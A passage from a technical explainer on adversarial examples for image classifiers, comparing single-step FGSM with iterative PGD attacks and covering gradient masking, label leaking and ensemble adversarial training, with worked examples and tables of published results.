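
L(δ) = δ − 2δ².

The slope is 1 − 4δ, which equals 1 at the start. FGSM therefore jumps to δ = 1, where the linear approximation gives a loss of 1. The actual loss there is −1, so the attack has lowered the loss instead of raising it. An attack that moves by 0.1 and recomputes the slope each time goes to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3. At 0.3 the slope is −0.2, so the attack steps back to 0.2 and then alternates between those two points, which both have a loss of 0.12. The true maximum is 0.125, at δ = 0.25.

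With a budget of 0.25 or less, FGSM would have found the exact maximum, because the slope stays positive up to that point. With a budget of 0.5, it would have ended at a loss of zero, no better than where it began. The true maximum cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. An attack that fools fewer images at a larger budget must therefore be missing some adversarial examples.

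### Taking many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe the basic iterative method, which does this in four lines:

1. Start at the original image, x_0 = x.
2. Compute the gradient g_t of the loss at the current image x_t.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign, then bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value. The result is x_(t+1).
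4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

They set the step size α to one level out of 255 and used ten steps for a budget of 8 levels and twenty for a budget of 16.

PGD works the same way but starts from a random point in the ball. Testers often repeat the whole attack from new random points, and each fresh run is a restart. A full version for images with values from 0 to 255 looks like this:

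1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range 0 to 255. This gives x_0.
2. Compute the gradient g_t of the loss at x_t.
3. Take a signed step: z = x_t + α · sign(g_t).
4. Project z back into the ball by moving any value more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip any value below 0 or above 255. The result is x_(t+1).
6. If the model misclassifies x_(t+1), stop and return it. Otherwise, store it if its loss is the highest so far.
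7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 for the chosen number of steps, then restart from line 1 for the chosen number of restarts. If nothing has fooled the model, return the stored point.

With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a pixel value that began at 120 and is now at 127 would move up to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. A value that began at 252 could reach 260 under the budget alone, but clipping limits it to 255. Line 6 matters because the loss can fall from one step to the next, so the last point does not always have the highest loss.

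PGD is stronger than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If it started at the original image and reused the gradient from there at every step, it would move straight towards the point FGSM finds and stop there.

The random start matters because a run from the original image can get stuck. Suppose an image has two pixel values, each of which the attacker can change by up to 1, and the loss is

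L(δ_1, δ_2) = 0.1δ_1 + 0.1δ_2 − δ_1δ_2.

Both slopes are 0.1 at the original image, so FGSM raises both values by 1 and reaches a loss of −0.8. The basic iterative method with steps of 0.1 moves to (0.1, 0.1) and stays there, with a loss of 0.01, because both slopes are zero. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.2) has a positive slope for the first value and a negative slope for the second, so it raises the first and lowers the second until it reaches (1, −1), where the loss is at its maximum of 1.

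### Evidence from many restarts

If the loss has many separate peaks, each run could get stuck on a different one, and the result would depend on luck. Mądry and colleagues tested this on ordinarily and adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 20 runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose at a similar rate each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

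PGD runs from different starting points ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. The loss dipped between two of these endpoints but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the ball contained many different high-loss points, and PGD reached equally high loss from almost any starting point.

Some perturbations that PGD found had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM can't find these, because its perturbation always has the largest positive dot product that the budget allows. PGD's perturbations also matched the original gradient less well as the budget grew, which we would expect from the Taylor term.

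Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist that gradient-based attacks don't find. Their evidence comes from networks with informative gradients. If a defence makes the gradients useless, all the restarts can reach similar losses because they have all failed.

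Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran PGD against a small MNIST network five times, with different random starts. The network's accuracy under attack stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%.

### How much FGSM misses on undefended models

Kurakin and colleagues compared single-step and repeated attacks on ImageNet using Inception v3, a network that classifies about 78% of clean images correctly. FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 levels out of 255. They also tested Step-LL, a single-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Repeating Step-LL in small steps raised the error rate above 99%. The table gives the undefended network's accuracy under each attack, with budgets in the same units. The FGSM row comes from an earlier point in training, when clean accuracy was 76.8%.

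| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Step-LL | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated Step-LL | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

An eightfold increase in the budget raised FGSM's success rate by only four percentage points, while iterated Step-LL went from fooling the network on most images to fooling it on nearly all of them. With a single step, Step-LL fooled the network less often at 16 levels than at 8, even though the network's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Step-LL overshot on some images, as FGSM did in the one-dimensional example.

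The basic iterative method did much worse than iterated Step-LL, so taking many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. This is possibly because the gradient of the loss for the true label almost vanishes when the network is very confident in that label. If the computer rounds that gradient to zero, the attack has no direction to follow. The loss for the least likely class is still steep then.

The accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD depends on the perturbation budget. On Hummel and colleagues' MNIST network, which had 98.63% clean accuracy, the gap was less than 0.1 percentage points at a budget of 0.02 of the pixel range. At 0.15, accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under twenty-step PGD. At 0.30, the network misclassified nearly every digit under both attacks, and the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

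*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports a similar pattern in eight undefended ImageNet networks. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way, and the other seven were first trained on unlabelled images. Under the smaller of two budgets, the ordinary network scored 38.83% against FGSM and 35.26% against twenty-step PGD. For four of the other networks, PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM. With a budget four times as large, the eight networks scored between 5.7% and 18.1% against FGSM, but no more than 1.5% against PGD.

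The gap is also large on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Syfullah and Khalil trained LLaVA-OneVision to judge whether statements about where objects are in a picture were true. They ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 and five random starts of 100 steps each. On 40 test examples, the model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on clean images to 50.0% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. The percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

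They also built 32 variants of the model with simulated quantum layers. Two of these scored 55.0% both on clean images and under FGSM, so a tester using only FGSM would have concluded that the attack had no effect. PGD reduced both to 0%, which shows that a single step can completely miss a model's weakness, although neither variant was much better than guessing on clean images.

### Transfer to other models

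The order can reverse in transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, a version with different activation functions, and the newer Inception v4. They generated adversarial examples from 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels. They kept the examples that turned the source network's correct answer into a wrong one, and measured how many also fooled each of the other networks.

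FGSM's examples transferred 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Examples from the basic iterative method transferred 30% to 46% of the time. Those from iterated Step-LL transferred only 9% to 15% of the time, even though they fooled the network they were generated on almost every time.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that an attack with many steps may overfit to the network it attacks. It exploits details of that network's loss that another network doesn't share, whereas a single large step depends on broader trends common to similar networks. They did not test this explanation.

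FGSM's advantage was smaller when the test included every altered image, even those that had failed on the source network. The other networks then misclassified 45% to 55% of FGSM's images and 40% to 51% of the basic iterative method's. Iterated Step-LL produced error rates of 27% to 35%, not far above the networks' error rate of roughly 22% on clean images.

FGSM examples do not always transfer better than PGD examples. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes PGD examples as more transferable. In Syfullah and Khalil's experiment, PGD examples made on a surrogate model reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy to 25.0%, half its accuracy under FGSM with full access to its gradients. The surrogate had a frozen backbone and a newly trained output layer, and it was probably closely related to the target, which would have made transfer easier.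 Tests of transfer should therefore include both methods.

### Why the gap shrinks on smoother models

If FGSM fails because of curvature, then a network with less curvature should be almost as vulnerable to FGSM as to PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by training a CIFAR-10 network normally, then training it on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through the data. The table shows the network's accuracy at a budget of 4/255 before and after the extra training.

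| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD fell from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by estimating the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature in each of 3,072 directions. They found that fine-tuning sharply reduced the largest eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images.

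A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its class scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the slope changes abruptly from one piece to the next. Comparing the gradients at two points a short distance apart can capture these changes, which matter to FGSM because it crosses many pieces in one step.

Curvature also affects how robust the network actually is. Suppose an attacker has to raise the loss by 1 and the slope in some direction is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move a distance of 1 in that direction. If the loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 2, moving a distance r raises it by r + r², so a distance of about 0.62 is enough. Assuming the quadratic approximation holds, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, both of which shrink as the largest curvature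 grows.

They then trained networks without adversarial examples, penalising changes in the gradient over short distances to keep curvature low. At a budget of 8/255, one such network scored 36.3% under twenty-step PGD. The same design scored 43.7% with adversarial training and 0.0% with ordinary training. Low curvature seems to cause much of the robustness that adversarial training provides. This complicates the 2014 view that networks are fragile because they are too linear. For a given slope at the original image, a more linear loss makes a network safer.

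FGSM and PGD agree less at larger budgets, even on smooth models. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the two attacks on image transformers during adversarial fine-tuning. Their perturbations were very similar at small budgets, but as the budget grew, they became less similar and FGSM reached a smaller share of the loss that seven-step PGD found. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the gap was about ten points at 8/255, compared with the 4.1 points found here at 4/255.

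A tester would expect a small gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy on a smooth, robust network, but a small gap doesn't show that a network is smooth or robust. Çağatan and colleagues found small gaps on undefended networks when the perturbation budget was small, and Hummel and colleagues found one when the budget was so large that both attacks succeeded almost everywhere. Both attacks also rely on the gradient, so they can fail together. Suppose a defender adds a final layer that rounds the class scores to the nearest whole number. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives neither attack a direction to move in. Accuracy would be high and nearly the same under both attacks, although almost all the adversarial examples that fooled the network before the change might still work.

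### Fair uses of FGSM

FGSM is a convenient first test of attack code because it needs only one gradient and has few settings. At a budget of 8/255, it should greatly reduce the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If it doesn't, the tester may have reversed a sign or given the budget in pixel levels from 0 to 255 to code that expects values between 0 and 1. Logistic regression allows a stricter check, because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for that model and the tester can calculate the correct loss from the weights.

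Comparing FGSM with PGD can also expose errors in the stronger attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) revisits an earlier finding, which reviewers had considered counterintuitive, that PGD was weaker than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets. The original PGD attack used steps of 0.01. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more. A step that is too small can leave part of the budget unused. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, move a value by at most 0.1, even if the budget is 0.3.

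FGSM is also worth including alongside PGD as a transfer attack, given Kurakin and colleagues' results. Its failure to transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, but any example that does transfer proves that an attacker can fool the target without access to its parameters.

A single FGSM step is most reliable as a quick way to show that a model is fragile, because each success is conclusive however crude the attack. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, tested a vision transformer that classified 97.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One FGSM step at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 22.58%, which is enough to reject a claim that the model is robust without trying a stronger attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which each image first fooled a model during a twenty-step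 PGD attack. For a model with ordinary training, the failures were concentrated at the first update, while an adversarially trained model failed at many different points in the run.

FGSM takes so little compute that evaluators are also tempted to make it their main test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the primary gradient-based test in a task for AI agents. The designers treat FGSM robustness as only one part of a model's security. But they trained the task's hardened models on FGSM examples, so those models' better scores may reflect resistance to that particular attack.

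## How single-step training defeats single-step tests

A network trained on single-step adversarial examples often becomes nearly as accurate on them as on clean images, but it can still misclassify almost every image under an attack that takes ten or twenty small steps. Training has reshaped the loss around each image so that a single gradient step usually misses the adversarial examples, most of which still exist.

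### Gradient masking

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that Papernot and Goodfellow helped to write, gives the example of a classifier that reports only its top label instead of probabilities. As with rounded class scores, this removes the gradient, so the attacker loses one way of finding adversarial examples, but all of them still work.

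Another way is to train a substitute model on labels the target returns, compute gradients on the substitute, and use the resulting examples against the target. Papernot's team did this to MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, training a logistic regression substitute using only the labels from 800 queries to each service. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the substitute's FGSM examples at a budget of 0.3, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer attacks can bypass any defence that hides gradients without correcting the model's wrong predictions.

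Gradients can also mislead an attack without vanishing. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences whose design always masks gradients, for example by randomising the input, from models that learn to mask them during training. Single-step adversarial training produces models of the second kind.

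### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to make adversarial training work at ImageNet scale. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with Step-LL examples generated from the network's current weights. For each example they drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16 levels out of 255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. In hindsight, this suggested that those networks were not truly robust, because a network that is truly robust at 16 levels must also be robust at 8.

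The trained network classified 77.6% of clean images correctly, 0.8 points fewer than an ordinary network. The table gives its accuracy under attack. The two iterated attacks were run on a slightly earlier version with 77.4% clean accuracy.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
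| Iterated Step-LL | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At 16 levels, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44.4 points under Step-LL, but by only 0.8 points under its iterated form. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget.

Trying several single-step attacks would not have revealed the problem. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one of them made the network more robust to all the others they tested. Doubling the number of filters in each layer brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but accuracy under iterated attacks remained far below clean accuracy.

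Kurakin and colleagues reported the failure against iterated attacks. They also tried training on iterated examples, but got no benefit and suggested that this might need much larger networks. Their transfer experiments reassured them somewhat, because iterated examples had rarely transferred from one ordinary network to another. They reasoned that an attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely on single-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist. Later experiments contradicted both parts of that reasoning.

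### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM examples, and it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images attacked with an FGSM perturbation of 8 levels. An attacker can always submit the clean image unchanged, so a competent attack should never raise accuracy.

Label leaking can occur because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient. The perturbation therefore depends on the label, and a network can learn to read the label from it. In logistic regression, the simplest example, FGSM adds −yε · sign(w) to the input, which is one fixed pattern for images with y = 1 and the opposite pattern for those with y = −1. A more flexible classifier could ignore the picture, detect which of the two patterns is present, and get the label right every time. A deep network's gradients vary from image to image, but one step still transforms the image in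 a simple and predictable way.

Two observations support this explanation. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested with Step-LL, one such attack, scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on images perturbed by 8 levels. The effect also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied perturbations.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label, but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label. When they re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the effect because the attack caused far more errors than that. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same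 pattern in other FGSM-trained networks, which were much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

Their remedy was to keep the true label out of the attack. They advised replacing it with the network's own most likely label for testing, and using Step-LL or a single step towards a random class for training. Training with the predicted label helped little. At 8 levels, a network trained that way scored 40.9% under FGSM, compared with 37.9% for an ordinary network.

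Avoiding the true label removes an absurd score but does not make the test any stronger. The Step-LL network did not leak labels in this way, yet its accuracy still fell to 1.5% under the iterated attack. There is also no reason to forbid an attack from using the label, since a real attacker usually knows what their own picture shows. Mądry and colleagues describe label leaking as overfitting to a weak attack, and take it as a sign that the network has too little capacity. Their own CIFAR-10 experiments support the overfitting claim better than the capacity claim. FGSM training left a standard network 3.5 points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, and the gap was larger, at 4.8 points, in a network with layers ten times as wide.

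### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the ImageNet result by looking at what single-step training minimises. Ideally, adversarial training would lower the highest loss anywhere in the ball. With FGSM it lowers the loss at one point:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x_FGSM, y), where x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)).

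The weights θ determine both the loss at the attacked point and, through the gradient, which point FGSM generates. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach the minimum loss in two very different ways.

One is to become robust, so that no point in the ball has a high loss:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.

The other is to make FGSM pick a harmless point while much worse ones remain:

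L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. It is global because the training loss is as low as it can be, so training does not favour the robust solution over it. The robust solution also requires more network capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that separating whole balls takes much more capacity than separating the images at their centres.

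Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where an agent scores well on its formal objective by doing something its designer did not want. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) concludes from this comparison that a defence may come to depend on gradient masking even when its designers are trying to avoid it.

### A masked loss in one dimension

A small example shows how little a network has to change to defeat a single-step test. Suppose the input is a single number, and the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 on the clean input, where δ = 0, and has a slope of +1 for δ between −0.05 and 0.05. Above 0.05, the loss falls by 1 per unit as δ increases. Below −0.05, it rises by 2 per unit as δ decreases.

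| δ | −1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1 and ends with a loss of 0.10, well below the loss on the clean input. The true maximum is 2.85, at the opposite end of the range. Outside a short stretch around zero, the loss rises to the left almost everywhere, towards that maximum. The misleading stretch covers only 5% of the range and changes the loss by no more than 0.05, so it barely hurts the network's performance on clean data. An attacker who checked the gradient at zero would find an ordinary slope of 1 rather than a flat loss.

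PGD with steps of 0.1 does not escape either if it starts from zero. It moves right to 0.1, where the slope is −1, so it moves back to zero and repeats. The loss is 1 at both points, so running the attack for 1,000 steps would not increase it.

A random start can help. PGD moves left to the maximum if it starts anywhere left of −0.05, but from further right it ends up bouncing back and forth across the ridge. A start drawn uniformly from the range succeeds with probability 0.95/2 = 47.5%, so ten independent restarts all fail with probability 0.525^10, or about 0.16%. In a real network, the odds depend on the shape of the loss in thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows them in advance.

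### Evidence from the trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in Kurakin's Step-LL-trained Inception v3 and in an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained the same way. They first measured how much of the maximum possible loss a single step achieves. Nobody can compute the true maximum, so they divided the loss after one Step-LL step by the loss that an iterated attack reached, and averaged over 1,000 test images. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the Step-LL-trained one. (They write that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but the figure is this ratio.) For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8%. Since the true maximum is at least as high as the loss the iterated attack found, a single step may achieve even less than these ratios suggest.

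The direction of the attack also changed. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02, or nearly perpendicular, on the adversarially trained one.

The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished. This network does not fit the description OpenAI had given a few months earlier, that adversarial training flattens the model and removes the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they saw sharp bends close to each image and a different overall slope further out, much like the ridge in the example above.

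They also searched for perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and could each fool the network, trying up to 100 directions for each of 500 images. With a budget of 10 levels or more, about 80% of the images had no such perturbations on the trained Inception v3, while most of the others had at least 90. The misleading gradients therefore hid the adversarial examples around most images, but a minority were highly vulnerable even to an attack that followed the gradient.

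Transfer attacks provided the most direct evidence that the white-box attacks had missed adversarial examples. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 with Step-LL at 16 levels, its error rate was 26.6% using its own gradients and 36.3% using examples from an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 22.0% on clean images. For the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the error rate was 21.4% using its own gradients and 31.0% using examples from Inception v4.

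An early sign of this appeared in 2014, when Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network made slightly more errors on examples transferred from another model than on white-box FGSM examples.

Training weakened the Step-LL attack itself, so that examples made on a trained network were less effective even against other networks. Examples made on the trained Inception v3 caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, an undefended network, while examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2%. If the trained network had simply memorised what Step-LL perturbations look like, the examples made on it should still have worked on Inception v4 as well as those made on the ordinary network.

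Tramèr and colleagues found the same on MNIST, even though they used the predicted label in FGSM to prevent label leaking. For two convolutional networks, one step initially reached 17% and 25% of the iterated attack's loss. After FGSM training, both ratios rounded to 0%. In another design, randomly blanking out some input pixels during training reduced the drop. The ratio fell from 25% to 8% with blanking and from 23% to 1% without it. Blanking probably makes the training examples more varied, so the network cannot rely on a single predictable perturbation. It did little for the other designs.

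### A random first step

If the misleading slope exists only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack called R+FGSM, which has two parts:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise),

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇_x′ L(θ, x′, y)).

The attack first moves every pixel value up or down by α at random. It then takes an ordinary FGSM step with the rest of the budget, so the total change never exceeds ε. It still computes only one gradient. R+Step-LL adds the same random move to Step-LL.

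On the one-dimensional loss with α = 0.5, the random move goes to −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The slope is negative at both points, so the second move goes left, either from −0.5 to −1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2.85, or from 0.5 back to zero. One gradient is therefore enough to reach the worst point half the time, although FGSM never reaches it.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet at 16 levels, with α set to half the budget.

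| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two steps of iterated Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL-trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL-trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random move helped against every network, even though it used half the budget. It helped by far the most against the trained Inception v3, where the error rate rose by 38.2 points. On that network, R+Step-LL also beat an attack that computed two gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction. The second trained network did not show this reversal, so its gradients were less misleading.

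Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, and its accuracy was above 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with twenty steps.

### Training method against test attack on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained a standard network and a wide one, with layers ten times as wide, in three ways each and tested every version at 8/255. All figures are accuracies on the full test set.

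| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | R+FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

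A tester who saw only the clean and FGSM results would choose the FGSM-trained wide network over the PGD-trained one, because it is three points more accurate on clean images and 39 points more accurate under FGSM. But under PGD it gets every image wrong, which is worse than a network with no adversarial training.

R+FGSM did not reveal the weakness of either FGSM-trained network. It left the wide one with 95.0% accuracy, even though adding a random step to FGSM had more than doubled the error rate on ImageNet. A random step helps only if it lands somewhere with an informative gradient, and on these networks it evidently did not. Against the PGD-trained networks, R+FGSM was weaker than plain FGSM, probably because it used part of its perturbation budget on an unnecessary random step. High accuracy under R+FGSM is therefore not much better evidence of robustness than high accuracy under FGSM.

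The wide FGSM-trained network was also vulnerable to adversarial examples made with other networks. Its accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but 53.7% on those from an independently trained ordinary network of the same size. PGD examples from a second copy, FGSM-trained from different initial weights, reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.0%.

That last result undermines the hope that iterated examples do not transfer. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the same pattern with smaller CIFAR-10 networks and perturbations of up to 16 levels. They trained a target network by Kurakin's method and attacked it with examples that the basic iterative method generated on other networks. The target's accuracy was 55.8% on examples from an undefended network, but only 28.5% on examples from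 another network trained by Kurakin's method. Examples from that defended network were weak against an undefended target, which still scored 60.1%.

Networks trained by the same method seem to have similar weaknesses. Kurakin's transfer tests used only ordinary networks, so they could not measure how well a defended network resists an attacker who trains a copy of the defence. Na and colleagues recommend testing a defence against adversarial examples from networks trained in the same way. An outsider who knows the training method needs only to train another network to produce such examples.

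### Training on other networks' examples

The degenerate solution is possible because the network's own weights determine the attack it trains against. Tramèr and colleagues therefore proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

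For each batch, the procedure randomly picks a source, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images with Step-LL examples from that source. It needs fewer gradient computations per batch than standard single-step training because the fixed networks' examples can be prepared in advance. But the examples are harder, so training took longer to converge. Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's network.

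To test resistance to transfer, Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples on three more networks not used in training. They ran 20 transfer attacks at 16 levels, and the last column of the table gives the highest resulting error rate.

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under its own Step-LL | Highest transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
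| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the highest transfer error by about seven points for both designs but raised the error on clean images by roughly half a point to two points. The error under the network's own Step-LL attack also rose, partly because the gradients had become informative again, which made the attack more effective. With three fixed networks, a single step reached 18% of the iterated attack's loss, compared with 19% on an ordinary network and 7% after standard Step-LL training. Two iterated steps once again did more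 damage than R+Step-LL.

But informative gradients do not make a network robust. Under white-box R+Step-LL and iterated Step-LL attacks, the ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to those of the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, which were around 65% for R+Step-LL. Under iterated Step-LL at 16 levels, Kurakin's network had misclassified 98.5% of images. Tramèr and colleagues presented ensemble training as a defence against attackers without access to the network, who can use these attacks only if adversarial examples made on another network transfer to it.

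They also proved a bound on the error under a future transfer attack. It applies if the new attack is, on average, not much stronger than those used in training, but a defender cannot know that in advance. The results on MNIST were mixed. For a fully connected network, training with examples from one fixed network raised the highest transfer error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while training with examples from three reduced it to 29.8%.

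The defence did well in a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, in which teams submitted attacks without direct access to the defences. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, achieved by an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the released model. This entry held up even against attacks that used the released model's gradients.

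Later work has treated ensemble training as a partial fix. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) argues that even PGD training can end in a degenerate minimum. Li and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples with a max-norm budget of 0.3, then tested it with attacks that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead. At a length of 4, the network scored 92.8% under PGD but 0.0% under their own attack, which averages the gradient over random nearby points. An ensemble-trained network scored about 65% under both attacks, so gradient masking did not seem to be weakening PGD much. The length limit was generous, though, since Mądry and colleagues note that perturbations of that length can make people misread the digits too. Li and colleagues saw no similar effect of PGD training on CIFAR-10.

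Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, still say that ensemble training improves robustness to black-box attacks but leaves networks vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments with FGSM training, FGSM and PGD raised the network's loss by similar amounts early in training. The large gap between them appeared only later, a change that the final scores don't show.

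## Catastrophic overfitting: the collapse during training

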